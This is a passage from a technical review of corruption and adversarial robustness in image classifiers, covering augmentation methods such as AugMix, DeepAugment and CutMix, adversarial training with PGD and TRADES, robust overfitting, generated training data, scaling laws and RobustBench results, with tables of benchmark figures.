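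Cutout and CutMix reduced errors on clean images but slightly increased them on corrupted ones, so an augmentation that improves clean accuracy may not improve robustness.

Most of AugMix's benefit comes from applying a single random chain of alterations to each image. On a WideResNet, one of the four architectures tested, this reduced the CIFAR-10-C error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%. Applying AugMix on top of MixUp raised the error to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the combined alterations may make some images resemble those of another class.

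AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. A later variant, *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), searches for the mixing weights that give the highest loss instead of drawing them at random.

### DeepAugment

AugMix uses the kind of operations found in any photo editor. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which produces stranger distortions by passing photographs through damaged neural networks. It starts with a network that outputs an image, such as one that compresses pictures or increases their resolution. It sets some of the network's weights to zero, flips their signs or transposes them, and alters the signals between layers in similar ways. The output still shows the object, but with odd colours, smears and textures. The researchers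 made one distorted copy of ImageNet with each of two networks, then trained on both copies and the clean images.

They tested the result on ImageNet-C and on a new dataset, ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Network and training | Mean corruption error, ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 63.9% |
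| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 60.4 | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50, both | 53.6 | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 69.3 | 58.7% |

(An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7 here and 80.6 in the AugMix experiments because the training code differed, so gains are comparable only within one set of experiments.)

The two augmentations work well together, which suggests they cover different kinds of damage. The gain on ImageNet-R matters because its images were not made with computer-generated corruptions, but it is modest. Even with both augmentations, ResNet-50 misclassifies more than half of the renditions, while the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies only 7.9% of normal photographs of the same 200 classes. Switching to the larger ResNet-152 helped about as much as AugMix did.

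Augmentation did better than pretraining on extra data on one measure and worse on another. For a larger network, ResNeXt-101, both augmentations together gave a mean corruption error of 44.5, while pretraining on about a billion Instagram images gave 51.7. On ImageNet-R, the pretrained network had a much lower error, 24.2% against 47.9%, but Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, so the network may have seen similar images during pretraining.

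Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on them from 58.7% to 51.7%. On the artificial blurs in ImageNet-C, the error fell from 65% to 45%, a drop almost three times as large. Networks trained on North American photographs of shop fronts had about twice the error rate on French ones. DeepAugment made the French results slightly worse, and AugMix improved them by about one percentage point.

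The network that produces the images does not need to be trained. A version of DeepAugment with random, untrained networks had an ImageNet-R error of 57.6%, marginally lower than the original's.

### Stylized and synthetic images

Accuracy on the small-image benchmarks has risen since then. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) combines TrivialAugment with two methods that use neural networks. The first uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make synthetic images that replace about half of the real ones in each pass through the training data.

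The second is style transfer, which repaints a picture with the textures of a painting. An encoder network turns both pictures into feature maps. If c is a feature map of the picture and s the matching one from the painting, the method replaces c with

σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A decoder then turns the adjusted features back into an image, with the original shapes and the painting's textures.

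Siedel and colleagues reasoned that generated images have good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, and that repainting would fix the textures. When they repainted half of the synthetic images for CIFAR-100, the Fréchet inception distance from real images, the usual measure of image quality, worsened from 3.32 to 13.06. Robustness was nevertheless highest at about that proportion. This fits their explanation, but the added variety alone might have had the same effect.

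The next table shows the accuracy on corrupted images when they added each component to ordinary training.

| Added components | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.84% | 24.61% |
| Synthetic images | 51.96% | 33.74% |
| Style transfer | 62.27% | 34.82% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87% | 39.40% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.10% | 44.41% |
| All three | 71.56% | 48.00% |

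On CIFAR-100-C, almost all of the improvement comes from style transfer and TrivialAugment, and synthetic images add only 1.5 percentage points. Synthetic images matter more on TinyImageNet-C, but the generator for that dataset was trained on ImageNet, which has many more photographs than Tiny ImageNet. Some of the gain may therefore come indirectly from extra real data.

Some popular additions did not help. MixUp and CutMix together lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C, 2.5 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 on TinyImageNet-C. AugMix's consistency loss, which triples the number of images per step, changed accuracy on the same benchmarks by +0.2, −0.8 and −2.9 points, respectively. Random erasing (similar to Cutout) combined with patches of noise helped on both CIFAR benchmarks but not on TinyImageNet-C. Augmentations that each work alone therefore do not reliably work in combination.

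Using these findings and training for 600 passes through the data, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C, though their results table lists 50.15% for TinyImageNet-C. The two CIFAR runs included random erasing and noise. The previous best method, NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and a form of MixUp inside the network, reached 92.8%, 72.78% and 41.31% in equally long runs. The gain is less than one point on CIFAR-10-C and about nine points on TinyImageNet-C.

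### Which unseen corruptions get easier

Training on one distortion sometimes does nothing for another that looks almost the same. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from 16 everyday classes with a single distortion, then tested them on other distortions. The networks outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and vice versa. Training on eight distortions at once did not solve the problem. When the researchers left out one of the two noise types, accuracy on it was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

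Training on one kind of noise can reduce errors on other kinds. In the DeepAugment experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor. Its corruption error fell from 80 to 51 on Gaussian noise and from 83 to 55 on impulse noise, the corruption most like salt-and-pepper, but only from 78 to 77 on motion blur.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, explain such patterns by how similar the training alterations and the test corruptions are to a neural network. They apply an alteration t to 100 images and record how much it changes the output of the network's last hidden layer, on average. This gives a vector f(t). They then draw 100,000 alterations from an augmentation method and measure how close the nearest one comes to the average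 vector of a corruption:

minimal sample distance = the smallest ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over all sampled alterations a

The training alteration nearest to a corruption is a better guide to a network's error on that corruption than the average alteration, because the network needs few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

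They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Subsets with horizontal shifts came much closer to motion blur, because several overlaid, shifted copies look like a blur. Subsets with solarizing, which inverts bright or dark areas, came closer to impulse noise, because both add stray bright pixels. The measure failed for some corruptions, such as changes in brightness.

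A high benchmark score is harder to interpret when the training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout from AugMix's pool because they might overlap with the test corruptions. TrivialAugment draws from the same original list, so a fair comparison requires removing the same operations. Mintun and colleagues argue that removing exact matches is not enough when a shift can have a similar effect to a blur. To test this, they made 30 new corruptions and built ImageNet-C̄ from the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities that gave an ordinary ResNet-50 about the same error on both benchmarks.

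| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over ordinary, C | Gain over ordinary, C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image, matches AugMix on the familiar corruptions but loses nearly all of its advantage on the new ones. The broader methods keep more than half of theirs on average, so they do provide some general robustness, but the gains vary widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on one striped noise pattern by 31 percentage points, but on inverse sparkles by only about two. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing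 corruptions into a set for development and a dissimilar set for the final test, as researchers already do with images. It still makes sense to train on a particular kind of noise if the camera is known to produce it. Resemblance between the training augmentations and the test corruptions is a problem only when the score is meant to predict performance on unknown damage.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results on the two benchmarks. Its method changes the network rather than the images. It keeps the half of the filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies. The mean corruption errors below are for networks without and with this method.

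| Training | ImageNet-C, without → with | ImageNet-C̄, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| MixUp | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |

For networks trained with AugMix or TrivialAugment, the refinement helps on ImageNet-C and slightly hurts on ImageNet-C̄, so a method that doesn't alter the images can also fit one benchmark better than another. The refinement lowers clean accuracy by more than a point in all four rows. The baselines slightly complicate the similarity account. MixUp improved on ordinary training by 5.0 on ImageNet-C and 8.0 on ImageNet-C̄. AugMix improved on it by only 3.9 on ImageNet-C, compared with more than 11 in the two earlier sets of experiments, so details of training seem to matter as much as the choice of augmentation. A modern training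 recipe, with stronger augmentation and better optimization, brought the ResNet-50 to 66.5 and 66.1 without the refinement.

### Augmentation alone against a gradient search

*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) compared earlier published claims about whether augmentation also helps against search-based attacks and found them contradictory. Three papers reported that MixUp made networks more resistant to attack, and one reported the opposite. Differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Some added adversarial training, and the attacks ranged from the single-step fast gradient sign method to PGD. All the tests combined the new augmentation with classical ones such as flips and rotations, and each used only one setting for the share of images to alter.

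Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues separated these factors. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with standard MixUp, MixUp applied to internal features, CutMix, Cutout or, for CIFAR-10 only, images from a diffusion model. They used each method alone and together with classical augmentation (crops, flips, rotation and colour changes), and altered between 10% and 100% of the images. Their baseline had no augmentation. They attacked every network with 100 steps of PGD.

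At a very small budget of 1/255, MixUp, its internal version and CutMix each made networks less robust than the baseline when used alone. The decline was generally larger when they altered more of the images. Cutout reduced robustness slightly, and generated images made little difference. Classical augmentation (flips, crops and rotations) improved robustness considerably, and every combination that included it also beat the baseline. Combining MixUp or CutMix with classical augmentation improved robustness less than classical augmentation alone, so classical augmentation probably accounts for the gains in the earlier papers.

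They also measured how often a small random change to an image altered a network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 the rate was about 1% or less, and networks with higher rates tended to do worse under PGD. Augmentation can therefore make a classifier's predictions somewhat more stable when an image changes slightly, but a search can still find small changes that alter them. Rotations, colour changes and blends cover only a few of the directions in which PGD can change an image.

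Even with perturbations limited to 1/255, PGD made every network in the study misclassify more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images. At the usual limit of 8/255, the error rate was about 99.75% or higher regardless of augmentation, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues still classifies 44% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

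## Adversarial training

Augmentation alone left CIFAR-10 networks with almost no robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training instead uses PGD at every training step to search for altered images that the current network misclassifies, then trains the network on them.

### The training loop

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10. In the simplest version of adversarial training, one training step goes as follows.

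1. Take a batch of labelled images, usually one or two thousand.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on every image, with a random start and ten steps of 2/255 inside the limit of 8/255.
3. Keep the altered images fixed, and compute the loss on them with their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
5. Discard the altered images. When a photograph comes up again, the search starts afresh, because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer be a bad one.

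Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the search has found the true maximum. PGD usually finds a point with high loss but not the maximum, so the gradient is an approximation.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, and a rough count gives the same ratio. If a forward pass through the network takes one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes about three, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the signals between layers. An attack step takes only two, because it needs no gradients for the weights, so ten attack steps take 20. The TRADES loss, described below, adds a forward pass on the clean image and one full training pass each on the clean and altered images, which brings the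 total to 27.

With a single-step attack, the simple version would take less than twice as much compute as ordinary training. This can work well, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) traces this to drift in the weights, which the training loss doesn't reveal because it is nearly flat between the robust solution and the collapsed one. Earlier remedies changed the attack or the loss, and the problem kept recurring in new forms.

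### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some allowed alteration would move across the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network from "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08% on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its robust error of 46.92% therefore consists of 15.08% natural error and 31.84% boundary error.

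Their method, TRADES, has one term in the loss for each part. For more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term with the KL divergence, which also appears in AugMix's loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · (the largest KL(p(x′)‖p(x)) over all x′ in the perturbation set)

Here p(x) and p(x′) are the network's class probabilities for the clean and the altered image. Some versions swap the two. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any change in the prediction caused by the alteration, whether or not the prediction was right, so the search needs no label. AugMix's consistency loss has a similar structure but uses random alterations instead of ones found by search.

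The weight β sets the balance between the clean loss and the divergence. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph of a cat and 0.4 on the altered version. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.75. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is about 3.9, almost all of it from the divergence. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have zero divergence but be useless as a classifier, and raising β moves training some way in that direction.

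Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with points on a line, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points, but a move of at most ε can always reach the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without such moves. The example is weaker evidence than it looks because the perturbation set is too large for the data. Moving a point into the next stripe also changes its correct label, so the moved points counted as errors are not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

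TRADES also needs careful testing. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the literature on robustness testing, notes a finding that TRADES masks gradients under some settings. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines this problem.

### Robust overfitting

An ordinary classifier usually keeps improving on test images, or at least gets no worse, when training continues for a long time. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, robust error rises on the test images while it keeps falling on the training images, an effect they named robust overfitting.

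On CIFAR-10, robust error under a ten-step PGD attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
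|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Changing the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the rise, and neither did changing the size of the network. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. With it, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Much of what had looked like the benefit of a better loss therefore came from stopping at the right time. (Choosing the stopping point on the test images, as in this comparison, makes both results look slightly better than they are.)

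Data augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, so Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and MixUp, along with penalties on large weights. These reduced the overfitting to varying degrees, but none did better than early stopping, and combining them with early stopping added little. The one exception was extra unlabelled images, which sometimes produced a more robust network, although results varied a lot from one point in training to the next. Two other studies from 2020 also found no benefit from augmentation.

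Random crops, the usual and mildest form of augmentation, did improve robustness, but stronger kinds seemed to add nothing further. Rebuffi and colleagues later measured a robust accuracy of 42.27% with no augmentation and 53.66% when they added a four-pixel border to each image and cropped it at random.

### CutMix and weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues overturned that conclusion in 2021 by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ that training adjusts, the program keeps a running average θ′ and updates it after every step:

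θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The averaged weights are used only for testing. With τ = 0.999, they mostly reflect the last thousand or so training steps, which is about ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training set at the batch size used.

Each network was trained with TRADES for 400 epochs, with the stopping point chosen using 1,024 held-out images. The networks were then tested with two of AutoAttack's searches and a third attack that targets each wrong class. All the networks in the table use weight averaging. The names of the WideResNets (WRNs) include their depth and width.

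| Network | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crops | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The 60.07% robust accuracy was a record for networks trained without extra data. CutMix also raised clean accuracy on the larger networks but lowered it on ResNet-18. The gain in robust accuracy was about two points on Tiny ImageNet and only half a point on SVHN, where pasting part of one image into another makes less sense because many images show several digits.

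The benefit of weight averaging depends on the augmentation used with it. For a WRN-28-10 trained with crops, averaging improved robust accuracy by only 0.8 points. With CutMix, the network's robust accuracy without averaging was about 52.5%, slightly less than with crops alone, and averaging raised it by about five points.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating the averaged network as an ensemble of the networks produced at successive points in training. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different errors. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later members worse, whereas CutMix keeps robust accuracy level after the learning rate drops. Three snapshots from one run had nearly the same robust accuracy, yet on 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

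Two further experiments support this account. Averaging over weights from further back in training always helped with CutMix, but with crops it helped only up to τ = 0.9925. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy from about 52.5% to 56.35%, so disagreement between networks is useful even without weight averaging. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still describes the combination as a significant improvement, and cites related work in which smoothing a network's weights and outputs also reduced robust overfitting.

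MixUp fits this explanation less well. Both MixUp and CutMix prevented robust overfitting, but MixUp improved on crops by only 0.91 points, compared with 3.06 for CutMix, probably because it makes an already difficult task too difficult. Robust accuracy with MixUp was highest when nearly all the weight went to one of the two images, and fell as the blending became stronger. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide on a 32-pixel-wide image.

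Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending damages fine detail across the whole image, while pasting a patch leaves the detail intact on both sides of the patch's edge. Inverting colours and reducing the number of brightness levels also change fine detail, and both reduced robustness as well. This is consistent with their explanation, but these operations differ from CutMix in other ways.

### Generated training images

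Adding new images to the training set can help even when altering the existing images more strongly does not. Robust overfitting disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large web collection, labeled by another classifier. Later work replaced these extra images with generated ones. Researchers train an image generator, usually a diffusion model, on the CIFAR-10 training set, produce millions of new images of each class, and run adversarial training on both the original and generated images.

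The table shows two networks before and after this change. The first two rows come from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the others from RobustBench. The two sources use slightly different attacks, but on networks of this kind their results usually differ by less than a tenth of a point.

| Training images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with crops | 54.44% | 57.17% |
| CIFAR-10 with CutMix, 2021 | 57.50% | 60.07% |
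| 1 million generated images added, 2021 | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images added, 2021 | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million (WRN-28-10) or 50 million (WRN-70-16) from a better generator, 2023 | 67.31% | 70.69% |

The 2023 results come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Its smaller network used a fifth as many generated images as the 2021 network above it in the table but scored almost four points higher. The generator's quality therefore seems to matter as well as the number of images, although longer training may explain part of the difference.

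Generated images help a great deal, as they can stop the network from memorizing how to resist attacks on particular images. They cannot add information about the world that was missing from the training set, because the generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs.

### Scaling laws and the limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With a perfect generator, one of these is

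loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. A worse generator raises both B and E.

According to the formulas, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good, and the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. The study's largest network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million examples, reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

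The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data from a perfect generator. Reaching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

To see what might cause the limit, they examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. They judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer clearly applied, and some of these showed no recognizable object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image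 look like an object of another class.

This is a serious problem for the benchmark because on small images a limit of 8/255 evidently does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

The agreement between the two figures of about 90% is less conclusive. The human figure comes from only three people, all from one team. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the same images but still misclassified roughly 11% of them, so perhaps a third of their errors on the altered images had nothing to do with the attack. The altered images also depend on the network under attack, and attacking a more robust network might produce images that deceive people more often. The predicted limit is extrapolated from WideResNets, and other architectures may follow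 a different curve.

### Diffusion features as a training signal

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from images, and its hidden layers come to represent what the images show. In February 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used these internal features as well as the generated images. They feed a slightly noisy copy of each clean training image to a frozen diffusion model and record its features. The classifier receives the version altered by PGD. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format, and the loss rewards similarity between the two:

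adversarial loss − λ · (cosine similarity of the translated features and the diffusion features)

with λ = 1.2. The diffusion model and the extra network are needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs no slower.

| Generated images | Network | Clean, without → with | Robust, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
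| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2, a vision transformer | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

The features help most when there are no generated images, which suggests that the benefits of the two methods partly overlap. With a million generated images, doubling the training time without the features raised robust accuracy to 63.96%, almost as high as with them, though clean accuracy stayed lower. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, 4 million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B network from 49.40% to 54.34%, and adding the features raised it to 56.42%.

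The benefit of diffusion features seems to depend on learning to generate images, not just on training with noise. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million generated images fell to 62.62%, below the level without any added features. The diffusion features are not very robust by themselves, though. A simple classifier built on them withstood very small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it still needed adversarial training to compete at 8/255.

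### Current leaders

RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest robust accuracy under any known attack, not by AutoAttack alone. It admits only classifiers that always give the same output for the same image, have usable gradients, and do not run an optimization to classify it, because standard attacks are unreliable otherwise. The leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 are as follows.

| Rank | Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
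|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse added to the network above | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson, WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng, modified WRN-70-16, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang, WRN-70-16, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its hidden features around their average. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) names a network modified this way as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the added operation lowers the robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

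The apparent gains of at least two other MeanSparse entries also disappeared under a suitable attack. One entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it modifies. On CIFAR-100, another fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the 42.66% of the network it modifies, which is the current leader on RobustBench.

That history is a reason for caution about a newer change. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the last layer of Bartoldson's network with one that compares an image's features with typical features for each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer masks gradients, and so tested it with a specially designed attack. The result is not on the leaderboard, and treating it as a record would be premature.

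### Search, augmentation, data and scale

The leaderboard allows a rough breakdown of the progress on CIFAR-10. The next table shows one path from ordinary training to the current leader.

| Main change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | – |
| PGD in the training loop, 2018 | 44.04% | 44.0 |
| Early stopping and a wider network, 2020 | 53.42% | 9.4 |
| Larger network, tuned settings, weight averaging, 2020 | 57.14% | 3.7 |
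| CutMix, 2021 | 60.07% | 2.9 |
| Generated images and longer training, 2023 | 70.69% | 10.6 |
| More computation and a better balance of network and data, 2024 | 73.71% | 3.0 |

The results for augmentation alone showed that the search is necessary, but improvements to the search explain very little of the 30 points gained since 2018. Mądry and colleagues already used seven PGD steps in training on CIFAR-10, and ten steps were still the norm in 2024. Researchers instead changed the data they ran the search on and how they trained the network on the results.

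Generated images made the largest difference after early stopping. Moving from CutMix to the 2023 generated images added 9.8 points for WRN-28-10 and 10.6 for WRN-70-16. The larger network was about three points better than the smaller one in every row of the earlier comparison, so size accounts for much less. However, the contributions depend on the order of the steps, and large datasets help only when there is enough computation to train on them.

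How much augmentation has contributed depends on how broadly it is defined. If it means only altering existing images, CutMix contributed about three points, and random crops, which every network in the table already used, probably contributed more. Generated images are also a kind of random augmentation, because the generator learns only from the original training set and draws images without regard to the classifier's errors. If they are included, augmentation accounts for well over a third of the progress since 2018, but only because a search then altered every image again.

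### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean and robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, but not the clean accuracy of a similar network trained in the ordinary way. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026) adds this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The gap in clean accuracy is the robust network's accuracy minus the ordinary network's, so a negative gap means the robust network is less accurate on clean images.

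For 94 of the networks, no published accuracy existed for the exact architecture after ordinary training, so Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. For example, Bunzel compared a WRN-70-16 with an ordinarily trained WRN-40-8, which has a clean accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Another 90 networks have an exact match, and two have neither an exact match nor a proxy.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean gap, with proxies | Mean gap, exact matches only |
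|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 networks) |

(One figure caption in the paper puts the highest clean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 networks at 64%, which the paper's own tables contradict.)

The CIFAR-100 result with proxies appears to contain a mistake. Bunzel gives a gap of 20.21 points for a WRN-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which implies that the ordinary network reaches 95.34%. That is exactly the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The largest CIFAR-100 gap, 34.48 points for a WRN-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 60.86%, implies the same figure. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of about 14 points from exact matches is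 therefore more believable than the 17.5 points from proxies, although it is based on only ten networks.

Comparing robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture still does not isolate the effect of the search, because their training data can also differ. About a quarter of the robust networks on the main CIFAR-10 list used extra data, and others used generated images, while the ordinary networks usually used neither. A fair test would train the same network on the same images with and without PGD. Bunzel recommends training ordinary versions of the architectures that now need proxies, which would solve part of the problem.

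The average also includes many old networks. The current CIFAR-10 leader reaches 93.68%, which is only 1.66 points below the WRN-40-8 proxy (95.34%) but 5.82 points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison (99.50%). On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.94% on clean images, 13 points below the best ordinary network.

Combining two networks can recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, it has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top entry. However, it requires running both networks, and the leaderboard marks it as using extra training data.

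## Random versus worst-case choice from the same transformations

Rotations and shifts allow a fairer comparison of random augmentation and adversarial training than pixel changes do. Both methods can use the same set of alterations, and researchers can then test the classifier on a dense sample of that set, so the result depends much less on how well the attack searches.

### Three searches over rotations and shifts

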